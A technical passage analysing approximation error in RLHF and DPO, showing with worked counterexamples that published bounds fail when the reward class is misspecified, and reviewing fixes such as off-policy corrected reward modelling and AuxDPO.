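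RLHF also has to account for $v^*$, but it does so in stage two, after the reward model is fixed. The value function then depends only on that model, $\mu$ and $\beta$, so the developer can estimate it by sampling responses, without collecting more comparisons from raters. DPO must learn both the reward and the value function from the comparisons alone. The proof covers responses of exactly two tokens and does not directly extend to longer ones, although the formula for $q^*$ applies recursively to responses of any length.

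## Approximation error when a reward model is learned first

The estimation bounds assumed that some weight vector reproduces the true reward exactly. In Assumption 6.1, Nika and colleagues ask for less: the linear class only has to contain a reward $r_{\omega^*}$ with

$$\max_{x,y}\,\big|r^*(x,y)-r_{\omega^*}(x,y)\big|\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}.$$

They still assume that the regularised optimal policy $\pi^*$ is log-linear, so only the reward class is too small. Their Theorem 6.1 then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to logarithmic factors,

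$$G(\hat\pi)\le D(\hat\pi)+\Theta\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right)+2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}.$$

A mismatch of 0.1 can add as much as 0.2 to the sub-optimality gap, no matter how many comparisons the raters provide. This is the constant extra error in the published claim about RLHF.

The factor of 2 arises because a reward model that is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ can overrate one response by $\epsilon$ and underrate another by $\epsilon$, so it can prefer a response whose true reward is almost $2\epsilon$ lower. This argument assumes that the reward model's error is at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The class contains such a model, but it remains to show that maximum likelihood finds it.

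### The step that fails

The proof in Appendix G starts from the inequality behind the RLHF estimation bound and inserts the best linear reward:

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E_x\sum_y(\pi^*-\hat\pi)(r^*-r_{\omega^*})+\mathbb E_x\sum_y(\pi^*-\hat\pi)(r_{\omega^*}-\hat r).$$

The first sum is at most $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2. For the second sum, Nika and colleagues write $\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$, citing their Theorem 4.1.

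That citation is not valid here. Theorem 4.1 assumes a realisable reward and uses the result of Zhu and colleagues that the maximum-likelihood weights approach the weights that generated the comparisons. When $r^*$ is not linear, the comparisons come from $r^*$ rather than from any weight vector, and $\omega^*$ is only the weight vector whose largest error is small.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood converges to a limiting fit $r^\circ$, whose weights minimise the expected loss over the compared pairs. Write $\nu$ for the distribution of those pairs, $\Delta r^*$ for the difference in true reward within a pair and $\Delta\phi$ for the difference in features. Then

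$$\omega^\circ=\arg\min_\omega\;\mathbb E_\nu\Big[-\sigma(\Delta r^*)\log\sigma(\omega^\top\Delta\phi)-\sigma(-\Delta r^*)\log\sigma(-\omega^\top\Delta\phi)\Big].$$

If $r^*$ is linear, every $\nu$ that covers the features leads to the same reward differences. Otherwise, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, so the learned reward depends on how often each pair appears under $\nu$.

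*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the consequence for language models. Developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of responses from the initial policy, so it converges to the best fit for those responses. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy to other responses, for which a different reward model in the class would fit better. RLHF can therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. Ackermann and colleagues see this as a cause of overoptimisation, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls.

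### A limiting fit with the wrong sign

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how large the error can be. Suppose three responses A, B and C have a single feature, such as scaled length, with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A slope of 1 gives fitted rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, each off by 0.1. No slope does better because the fitted reward of A is always 0, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}=0.1$.

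Now suppose raters compare only A and B. A is better by 0.1 and its feature is lower by 0.1, so the slope that matches the raters' choices exactly is $-1$. The fitted reward of C is then $-1$, although C is the best response by far. A slight preference between two short responses has become a strong preference against long ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, RLHF picks A, and the gap is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Theorem 6.1 gives 0.2, because the estimation term and the regularisation bias both vanish in this limit. (DPO with the same single feature fails identically.)

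Nika and colleagues include only rewards between 0 and 1 in the class, which limits the slope to values from 0 to 1 and excludes $-1$. The closest allowed slope is 0, which gives all three responses the same fitted reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform, its expected reward is 0.33 and its gap is 0.57.

The theorem therefore fails under its own definitions. At $\beta=0.1$ the regularised gap of the uniform policy is 0.46, more than twice $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The coverage factor $\Lambda_R$ does not explain the failure, because the squared feature difference between A and B is 0.01, so $\Lambda_R$ is 10 and the estimation term still goes to zero. The remaining assumption also holds, since a policy class with one indicator feature for each response contains $\pi^*$ when its weight bound is large enough.

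The table gives the limiting fit for different sets of comparisons, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$.

| Pairs that raters compare | Limiting slope | Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only, any slope allowed | −1 | 0, −0.1, −1 | 0.83 |
| A and B only, rewards kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.57 |
| 98% A and B, 2% A and C | 0.18 | 0, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.22 |
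| All three pairs equally often | 0.88 | 0, 0.09, 0.88 | below 0.001 |

The mismatch is 0.1 in every row, but the gap ranges from almost zero to more than 0.8. A few comparisons with C have a large effect because the feature difference between A and C is ten times that between A and B. The slope turns positive once these comparisons make up about 1.3% of the data.

### How poor coverage amplifies the mismatch

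This effect also occurs in ordinary regression. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies a learner that fits a function on one distribution of inputs and uses it on another. The learner's function class contains a function within $\epsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and no input is more than $C$ times as likely under the second distribution as under the first. Even with infinite data, least squares can have a mean squared error of almost $C\epsilon^2$ on the second distribution, while that function's error is at most $\epsilon^2$. The paper calls this misspecification amplification.

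The construction needs only two candidate functions. One is wrong by $\epsilon$ everywhere, and the other is wrong by $\sqrt C\,\epsilon$ on a region with training probability $1/C$ and exact elsewhere. Both have a mean squared training error of $\epsilon^2$, and a tiny change makes least squares choose the function with the concentrated error. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $C=16$, that function is wrong by 0.2 on one sixteenth of the training inputs. If it is then used only on inputs from that region, its mean squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.0025 in training.

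The same argument gives a corrected version of Theorem 6.1. On any pair, $r_{\omega^*}$ misjudges the reward difference by at most $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The logistic loss has curvature at most $1/4$, so the loss of $r_{\omega^*}$ exceeds the smallest possible loss by at most $\frac18(2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}})^2=\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^2/2$. The limiting fit has the lowest expected loss in the class, so on average it does at least as well. For rewards between 0 and 1 the curvature is at least $s=\sigma'(1)\approx0.197$, which turns the bound on the loss into a bound on the error:

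$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r^\circ)^2\big]\le\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^2}{s}.$$

The regularised gap depends on a different set of pairs, with one response from $\pi^*$ and the other from $\hat\pi$. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability of such a pair and its probability under $\nu$. Then, with unlimited data,

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{s}}\approx 2.3\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\sqrt C.$$

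With $C=1$, this is close to the published $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. With $C=25$, a mismatch of 0.02 can add 0.23 to the sub-optimality gap instead of 0.04. In the example with only A and B, option C is never compared, so the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Coverage of the features also gives a valid bound, but the coverage factor then has to multiply the mismatch as well as the estimation error. Comparing $\omega^\circ$ with $\omega^*$ under the same curvature condition leads to

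$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\left(2+\frac{\Lambda_R}{s}\right)\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}.$$

In the example, this bound is about 5.3, which holds but is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. With 100 features, $\Lambda_R$ is at least 5, so the multiplier is at least 27, and a mismatch of 0.01 could cause a loss of 0.27.

With finite data, the estimated weights still approach the limiting weights at a rate of $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ under good coverage, so the estimation term in Theorem 6.1 still holds with the limiting weights as the target. Redefining $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ as the largest error of the limiting fit also makes the theorem correct, but the mismatch then depends on which pairs the raters saw as well as on the features, so a developer cannot calculate it without knowing those pairs.

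Amortila and colleagues also show that least squares causes part of the amplification. Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least $3\epsilon$. A candidate can then no longer offset a large error in one region with slightly better predictions everywhere else. As the sample grows, the squared error in use is of order $\epsilon^2$, regardless of $C$. They prove this for numerical labels and a finite class of functions, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to pairwise comparisons.

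They apply the method to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. The method avoids amplification there if the data satisfy a coverage condition based on density ratios. They also cite earlier lower bounds, which imply that no method can avoid amplification under a different condition that measures coverage by how the errors of a value function transfer from the data to the policy. A coverage condition that suffices for a realisable reward may therefore not suffice for a misspecified one.

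### When the mismatch costs much less than $2\epsilon$

So far the limiting fit has been worse than the best linear reward. If the learned reward is in fact within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$ on every response, Theorem 6.1 is too pessimistic about the regularised gap. The second-order bound applies to any error in the reward, whether it comes from few data or from a small class:

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

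The quadratic bound requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy for the learned reward. It is smaller than the linear bound $2\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $4\beta$. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the quadratic bound is 0.0125 and the linear bound is 0.10.

There is little room to improve it in general. Take two equally good responses and a uniform reference policy, and let the reward model overrate one by 0.05 and underrate the other by 0.05. At $\beta=0.1$ RLHF gives the overrated response a probability of 73%, and the regularised gap is 0.011. (The true reward does not suffer at all in this case. The whole loss is a needless KL penalty.)

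In other cases the bound is far too high. When raters compare all three pairs equally often in the example with A, B and C, the largest reward error is 0.1, so the bound at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.05, but the actual regularised gap is about 0.00002. The exact formula for the gap contains the variance of the reward error under policies between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. These policies almost always choose C, so errors on A and B add little to the variance.

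The same formula shows how coverage enters at second order. If no pair is more than $C$ times as likely under those intermediate policies as under $\nu$, the limiting fit satisfies

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\frac{C\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^2}{4s\beta}\approx1.3\,\frac{C\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}^2}{\beta}.$$

Tuning $\beta$ can improve the constant in the guarantee for the full gap $G$, which also includes the regularisation bias, but the guarantee stays proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $K=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\|\mu)$ as before, the bound is $\beta K+\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and its minimum is $\varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$, at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{2K}$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $K=1$, the best temperature is 0.035 and the bound is 0.071, somewhat below the bound of $2\varepsilon=0.10$ for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward. For $K=6.9$, the minimum is 0.19, so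 the $2\varepsilon$ bound is better.

### Enlarging the reward class

The most direct remedy is to add features until $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is small. Sometimes nothing else works, as with the short, medium and long summaries, where the fitted reward was constant even with balanced comparisons. The proof of Proposition 5 in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses the reverse case, in which two good responses have true reward $r$ and a bad one with reward 0 has the average of their features. RLHF again returns the reference policy, for any $\beta$ and $r$. If that policy is uniform, a mismatch of $r/2$ produces a gap of $r/3$.

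Such a shortage of capacity is plausible in practice. The paper mentions a 175-billion-parameter policy trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

As with the summaries, adding the square of the feature is enough for A, B and C, because the reward $-1.2\,\phi+2\,\phi^2$ reproduces every true reward difference. But if raters compare only A and B, the data determine just one combination of the two weights. The weights $(-1,0)$ and $(-1.2,2)$ then fit equally well, although $(-1,0)$ ranks C last and $(-1.2,2)$ ranks it first. Extra features therefore help only if the comparisons cover them. The problem is now easy to detect, because $\Lambda_R$ is very large.

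New features also increase the estimation error. If the compared responses resemble those of the final policy, each feature adds roughly $1/(\beta n)$ to the regularised gap, while a mismatch of $\varepsilon$ adds up to $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. Both terms scale as $1/\beta$, so the temperature doesn't affect which is larger. With 10,000 comparisons, removing a mismatch of 0.05 can offset the estimation error from about 12 additional features, ignoring constants.

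### Changing which comparisons count

A developer who cannot improve the features can still change the distribution $\nu$. The obvious way is to ask raters to compare responses from the current policy, which brings $C$ down as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues object that this is slow and expensive, and they reuse the existing comparisons instead. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies the loss of each comparison by an importance weight,

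$$w(x,y^w,y^l)=\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)\,\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\mu(y^w\mid x)\,\mu(y^l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the raters' verdict are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weighted loss has the same expectation as the ordinary loss on fresh comparisons from $\pi$, and minimising it gives the limiting fit for the current policy without new labels.

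Suppose that $\mu$ produces A and B with probability 49.5% each and C with probability 1%, and that raters compare pairs drawn from $\mu$. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$, the resulting policy chooses C 41% of the time and has a gap of 0.50. Under that policy, the comparison weights are 0.33 for A with B, 19 for A with C, and 30 for B with C. Refitting the same reward class once with these weights gives a slope of 0.90. The new policy chooses C 98% of the time, and its gap falls to 0.02, about the same as that of $\pi^*$.

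The method works only if $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi$ can. Language models meet this condition formally, because they give every sequence of words a positive probability. With a finite dataset it is much less reassuring. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues for the weighted fit is proportional to the largest weight $W$,

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_n+W\,C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

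where $\mathfrak R_n$ measures the richness of the reward class at sample size $n$ and $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. Since the second term falls like $1/\sqrt n$, a weight ten times as large requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

Weights on long responses can be huge. If training raises the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5%, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 17,000, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million. One standard correction is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 reduces a weight of 300 million to about 7, but introduces some bias towards the original distribution.

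In principle the weights change after every policy update. Refitting the reward model that often takes too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it once every $k$ updates. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, their method gave better policies than standard RLHF and DPO. They do not claim that it always reaches the optimal policy. Reweighting finds the best reward in the model class for the current policy, but that reward may still be poor if the class is too small.

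*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a related approach that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiment, training was faster and true reward on a separate evaluation set was higher than with a fixed reward model.

### A loss that follows the value of the policy

Maximum likelihood rewards accurate predictions of the raters' choices, which is only indirectly related to how good the final policy is. Appendix B of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* asks which loss a reward model should minimise if its sole purpose is to produce a good policy. Let $\pi_r\propto\mu e^{r/\beta}$ be the optimal policy for a candidate reward $r$. The gradient of its regularised value, with the sign reversed, equals the gradient of

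$$\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_r}\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r)^2\big],$$

provided that the sampling distribution $\pi_r$ stays fixed during differentiation. (The paper's version lacks the factor $1/\beta$, which does not affect the location of the minimum.) Improving the policy therefore amounts to reducing the squared error of reward differences, measured on pairs from the policy itself.

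Unlike this loss, maximum likelihood uses pairs from the dataset and measures errors in preference probabilities instead of rewards. For small errors, measuring probabilities multiplies each pair's contribution by the slope $\sigma'(\Delta r)$. This slope is 0.25 for equal rewards and 0.197 for a difference of 1, so the weighting hardly matters when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the choice of pairs matters more. But if raters agree 95% of the time on some pairs, the slope there is only about 0.05, and errors on those pairs get a fifth of the weight of errors on pairs with nearly equal rewards.

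The squared loss can't be used directly because nobody observes $\Delta r^*$. The paper discusses a technique from online DPO that samples pairs more often where the slope is small. This sampling needs probabilities that a reward model cannot easily supply if it scores only complete responses. It also relies on a linear approximation of the sigmoid, which can be poor when the reward model is badly misspecified. Another candidate is a squared loss whose target is half the difference between the two preference probabilities. Raters' choices provide an estimate of this target, but the target is not equal to the reward difference. It is 0.12 when the true difference is 0.5, and 0.23 when the true difference is 1. The paper acknowledges that it offers no alternative to maximum likelihood that is both well founded in theory and effective in practice.

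Even with $\Delta r^*$ known, sampling only from the current policy can leave training stuck at a poor policy. In the example with A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy, $\beta=0.1$ and a starting slope of $-1$, the policy chooses C about three times in 100,000. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on pairs of A and B, which the slope of $-1$ already fits. Gradient descent with small steps stops at a slope of about $-0.96$, where the policy still almost never produces the best response. A developer who collects comparisons from the current policy should therefore include some responses from other sources.

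## Approximation error when the policy is fitted directly

Nika and colleagues also bound the gap of DPO for a true reward that is not linear in $\phi$. As before, they assume that the policy features can reproduce every reward feature. Their Theorem 6.2 then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G(\tilde\pi)\le D(\tilde\pi)+\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_P d_P}{\beta n}\right)+\min\Big\{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}},\;O\big(\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big)\Big\},$$

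where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear fit to the regularised optimal policy $\pi^*$. The $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ inside the minimum is the same constant that they add for RLHF. The alternative to it carries a factor of $\beta$, which the developer controls. If $\beta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the KL divergence stays bounded, that alternative shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and so does the estimation term. Their claim that DPO can tune its extra error away rests on this argument.

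### If the optimal policy is log-linear

The main text of the paper assumes that $\pi^*$ is log-linear. In that case $\pi_{\theta^*}$ equals $\pi^*$, the divergence is zero, and DPO has no approximation error at any temperature. But in Appendix G, Nika and colleagues note that $\pi^*$ may not be log-linear when the reward is nonlinear, and they treat $\pi_{\theta^*}$ as an approximation.

When the reference policy is also log-linear, the main-text assumption implies that $r^*$ is linear in the policy features $\psi$, up to a constant for each prompt. This is because the implicit reward of $\pi^*$ is linear in those features and equals the true reward up to such a constant. The true reward then lies outside the reward class only because the reward features $\phi$ lack something that $\psi$ contains, as when the reward model uses only length and the policy uses length and its square. Giving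 the reward model the features $\psi$ would remove the approximation error from RLHF as well. DPO's advantage in this case therefore comes from its richer features, not from skipping the reward model.

(The paper states the condition on the features in terms of the column spaces of the two feature matrices. With the matrices laid out as the paper defines them, the proof needs the row spaces.)

### The divergence grows as the temperature falls

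That leaves the appendix's case, where $\pi^*$ is not log-linear and the argument depends on a bounded divergence. But $\pi^*$ itself changes with $\beta$. As the temperature falls, $\pi^*$ puts almost all its probability on the best response, and any policy that still produces other responses moves further away from it. The identity behind the DPO derivation shows how fast. For a fixed policy $\pi$, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability,

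$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathcal V(\pi^*)-\mathcal V(\pi)\;\longrightarrow\;V(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})-V(\pi)\qquad\text{as }\beta\to0.$$

The left-hand side is the term in Theorem 6.2, and its limit as $\beta \to 0$ is the ordinary sub-optimality gap of $\pi$. Unless $\pi$ is optimal, the divergence grows like $1/\beta$ and cancels the factor $\beta$ in front of it. Assuming the divergence stays below a constant $K_0$ therefore amounts to assuming that the log-linear policy has a regularised gap of at most $\beta K_0$, which is roughly what the theorem was meant to establish.

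The following example, again not taken from the papers, shows the size of the effect. Three responses have a single feature with values $-1$, $1$ and $0$, so the third response sits at the midpoint of the other two. Their true rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. A log-linear policy gives the third response a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}},$$

which is never more than one third and reaches one third at $\theta=0$. The uniform policy also pays no KL penalty, so it is the best log-linear policy at every temperature.

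| $\beta$ | Divergence from $\pi^*$ | Theorem's term, $\beta\times$ divergence | Regularisation bias $D$ | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 5.57 | 0.557 | 0.110 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 65.6 | 0.656 | 0.011 | 0.667 |

The term rises towards $2/3$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. The policy is the same in every row and loses the same amount of reward, so lowering the temperature only moves the loss from the regularisation bias to the approximation error. The other option in the minimum, $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, is always larger. Any linear reward gives the third response the average of the other two scores, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is at least 0.5 and $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is at least 1.

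DPO returns the uniform policy here only if raters compare the third response equally often with each of the others. Suppose they compare it with the first response twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs. The third response usually wins, which suggests that a higher feature value is better, and with unlimited data the implicit reward has a slope of about 0.13. It therefore ranks the second response first, although that response's true reward is 0. The gap is then 0.67 at $\beta=1$, 0.80 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.00 at $\beta=0.01$. Lowering the temperature in line with the theorem makes the policy worse than the one DPO started from.

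For some nonlinear rewards, the divergence stays bounded. Suppose a single weight vector scores a best response above all inferior ones for every prompt. Scaling up that vector gives log-linear policies that almost always choose a best response, and their divergence from $\pi^*$ stays bounded. This condition is weaker than requiring a linear reward, because only the top of the ranking has to be right. It fails in the example because a midpoint can never score highest. It also fails if length is the only feature and raters want a short answer to one prompt and a long answer to another.

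The temperature argument is therefore partly right. But a linear reward model whose weights rank the right response first also leads RLHF to a nearly optimal policy at low temperature, and both methods still have to learn such weights from the data.

### The bound on the weights

The proof in Appendix G has a further problem with small temperatures. It first replaces the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and counts the difference as estimation error, citing Theorem 4.2. The theorem doesn't justify this step, for the same reason as in the RLHF proof. In the slope example, when raters compare only A and B, DPO with the same single feature has a regularised gap of 0.77 at $\beta=0.1$, even with unlimited data, whereas $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is 0.2.

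The rest of the proof must bound the average of $\beta\log(\pi_{\theta^*}/\pi^*)$ under $\tilde\pi$. Nika and colleagues multiply the divergence by $Ye^{2B}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible responses and $B$ is the bound on the weights. They use this factor because no policy in the class can give a response more than $Ye^{2B}$ times the probability that another policy in the class gives it. The step is not valid in general, because the logarithms can be positive or negative and the factor bounds only the positive ones. Even if we accept the step, the $O(\cdot)$ in the theorem omits this factor, which matters a great deal.

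With a uniform reference policy, the implicit rewards of two responses differ by at most $2\beta B$. Representing a difference of 1 therefore requires $B\ge1/(2\beta)$, so $e^{2B}$ is at least $e^{1/\beta}$. This lower bound is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$, before multiplying by the number of responses. As $\beta$ decreases, the factor $\beta$ shrinks too slowly to offset this growth.

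Keeping $B$ fixed avoids the explosion but shrinks the range of implicit rewards. With $B=5$ and $\beta=0.01$, the largest possible difference is 0.1, so the model can predict a win rate of at most 52.5%, even for pairs on which raters agree 73% of the time. No weights within the bound can fit such data. Since $\log\sigma$ is nearly a straight line over so small a range, maximum likelihood goes to the edge of the allowed region, in the direction

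$$g=\mathbb E\big[\psi(x,y^w)-\psi(x,y^l)\big],$$

the average difference between the features of winners and losers. This is a much cruder estimate than logistic regression, because it ignores correlations between features. If raters care only about citations, but responses with more citations also tend to be longer, DPO in this regime will reward length too.

### What DPO converges to

So far the bound has used the best log-linear policy as a stand-in for the one that DPO learns. Gopalan and colleagues work out where DPO actually ends up. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times that raters compare $y$ with $y'$ for prompt $x$, and let $p_r$ be the win probability under a reward $r$. Their Proposition 1 shows that the implicit reward of the DPO policy is

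$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\beta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal R_\beta$ contains the implicit rewards of all policies in the class. This is the limiting fit of a reward model again, with a different set of available rewards, and it depends on the counts in the same way unless $r^*$ belongs to the set.

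The best policy in the class minimises the divergence from $\pi^*$, which weights errors by how often the policy itself produces each response. DPO instead weights errors by how often raters saw each pair. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that, for this reason, DPO can fail to find the best policy in its class even with unlimited data.

When the policy and the reference policy are both log-linear, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta_\mu$, and $\theta$ is unrestricted, the DPO loss depends on $\theta$ only through $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$. The fitted implicit reward is therefore the same at every temperature $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ affects how strongly the policy follows the fitted ranking, but it cannot correct that ranking.

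Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one weight, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform, so its expected reward is 1. A negative $\theta$ favours the best response, $a_2$, so this policy class can improve on the reference policy.

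Now suppose that 50 of 60 comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, and the other two pairs have five each. Raters mostly prefer $a_1$ to $a_3$, and the policy can fit this preference only with a positive $\theta$, which also makes $a_2$ less likely. DPO gives $\theta=0.40$. The probability of the best response, $a_2$, falls from 33% to 21%, that of the second-best, $a_1$, rises to 47%, and the expected reward drops to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO instead gives $\theta=-0.43$ and an expected reward of 1.17.

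Solving the fitting problem for other counts shows that, when the two less frequent pairs have equal counts, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ make up more than about 65% of the data.

These failures come from an imbalance between pairs of responses. The analysis rules out noise and poor optimisation by assuming unlimited data and an exact minimum. The example also satisfies the global coverage condition that earlier work linked to the success of DPO, because no policy can give a response more than three times its reference probability.

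Gopalan and colleagues present the example for large $\beta$, where they can approximate the implicit rewards by linear functions. For this policy class the implicit rewards are exactly linear, up to a constant, so the failure occurs at every temperature. The example also shows that the term in Theorem 6.2 can be small when DPO's gap is large. If the rewards are halved to lie between 0 and 1 and the counts stay unbalanced, then at $\beta=0.1$ a log-linear policy with a large negative weight is almost identical to $\pi^*$, and $\beta$ times its divergence is below 0.001. The regularised gap of the DPO policy is 0.51, so the bound holds here only because its hidden constant is enormous.

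By contrast, Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with an accurate reward model never reduces the expected reward in this way. The reference policy is in the class and has no KL penalty, so the policy that maximises reward minus penalty must have at least as much expected reward as the reference policy. The reward model's accuracy is essential, because a reward model with the same single feature, fitted to the same 60 comparisons, would learn the same wrong ranking.

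### Where RLHF goes instead

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) first ask which policy in the policy class RLHF would produce if it used the true reward. They answer this for large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to $\mu$. Let $s(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at the reference weights. It describes how a small change in each weight alters the probability of a response. For log-linear policies, $s(x,y)$ is the feature vector minus its average under $\mu$.

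Near the reference policy, the expected reward changes linearly with the weights and the KL penalty grows quadratically. The best weights are therefore approximately

$$\theta_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\approx\theta_\mu+\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[s(x,y)\,r^*(x,y)\big],\qquad F=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[s(x,y)\,s(x,y)^\top\big],$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and $F^\dagger$ its pseudo-inverse. This has the form of a natural policy gradient step, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. It is also a linear regression of the true reward on $s$, with responses weighted by their probability under $\mu$.

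Many rewards lead to the same weights. Adding a function $\delta$ to the reward has no effect on $\theta_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ if

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[\delta(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big]=0.$$

Such a $\delta$ is a part of the reward that no small change of the weights can exploit. It has no effect on the policy optimisation step of RLHF. It does affect DPO, because it influences the raters' choices and DPO fits those choices using $\theta$ alone. This distorts the weights by an amount that depends on the counts.

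In the example, $s$ is 1 for $a_1$, $-1$ for $a_2$ and 0 for $a_3$. The condition on $\delta$ then requires $\delta(a_1)=\delta(a_2)$. The true rewards split as

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The first vector is an implicit reward with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, which favours $a_2$. The second does not affect RLHF, but it is large and gives $a_1$ a much higher value than $a_3$, so frequent comparisons of those two responses distort DPO's fit.

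Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that makes the split part of the fitting problem. It adds an offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response and fits $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to the condition above. At least in the linear approximation, implicit rewards and permitted offsets can together represent any reward, so the model can match every preference probability exactly and the counts no longer affect the answer. According to Proposition 9, the fitted $\theta$ equals the RLHF solution up to a small error for large enough $\beta$.

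On the unbalanced data, AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.199. The paper also tests IPO, an alternative to DPO proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the probability of preferred responses high. Both reach an expected reward of 0.969, which is lower than the reference policy's. On the balanced data, the expected reward is 1.20 for AuxDPO, 1.17 for DPO and 1.03 for IPO.

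The reported values of $\theta$ match $\beta=1$. By direct calculation, the best policy in the class at that temperature is near $\theta=-1$, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far, to $\theta=-0.50$. This is exactly the value the linear approximation gives, but $\beta=1$ is too small for that approximation to be accurate when rewards differ by 2.

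At low temperatures even the direction can be wrong. For example, suppose four equally likely responses have features $-1$, $-0.9$, $0.5$ and $1$, and rewards 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The regression slope is positive, so AuxDPO favours the last response, although a large negative weight would concentrate the policy on the first response, which has reward 1. AuxDPO's guarantee applies to large $\beta$ and does not cover the limit $\beta \to 0$ that the temperature argument of Nika and colleagues requires.

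AuxDPO also needs comparisons that determine the rewards. If raters never see a response, the data don't constrain its offset, so many values of $\theta$ fit equally well.

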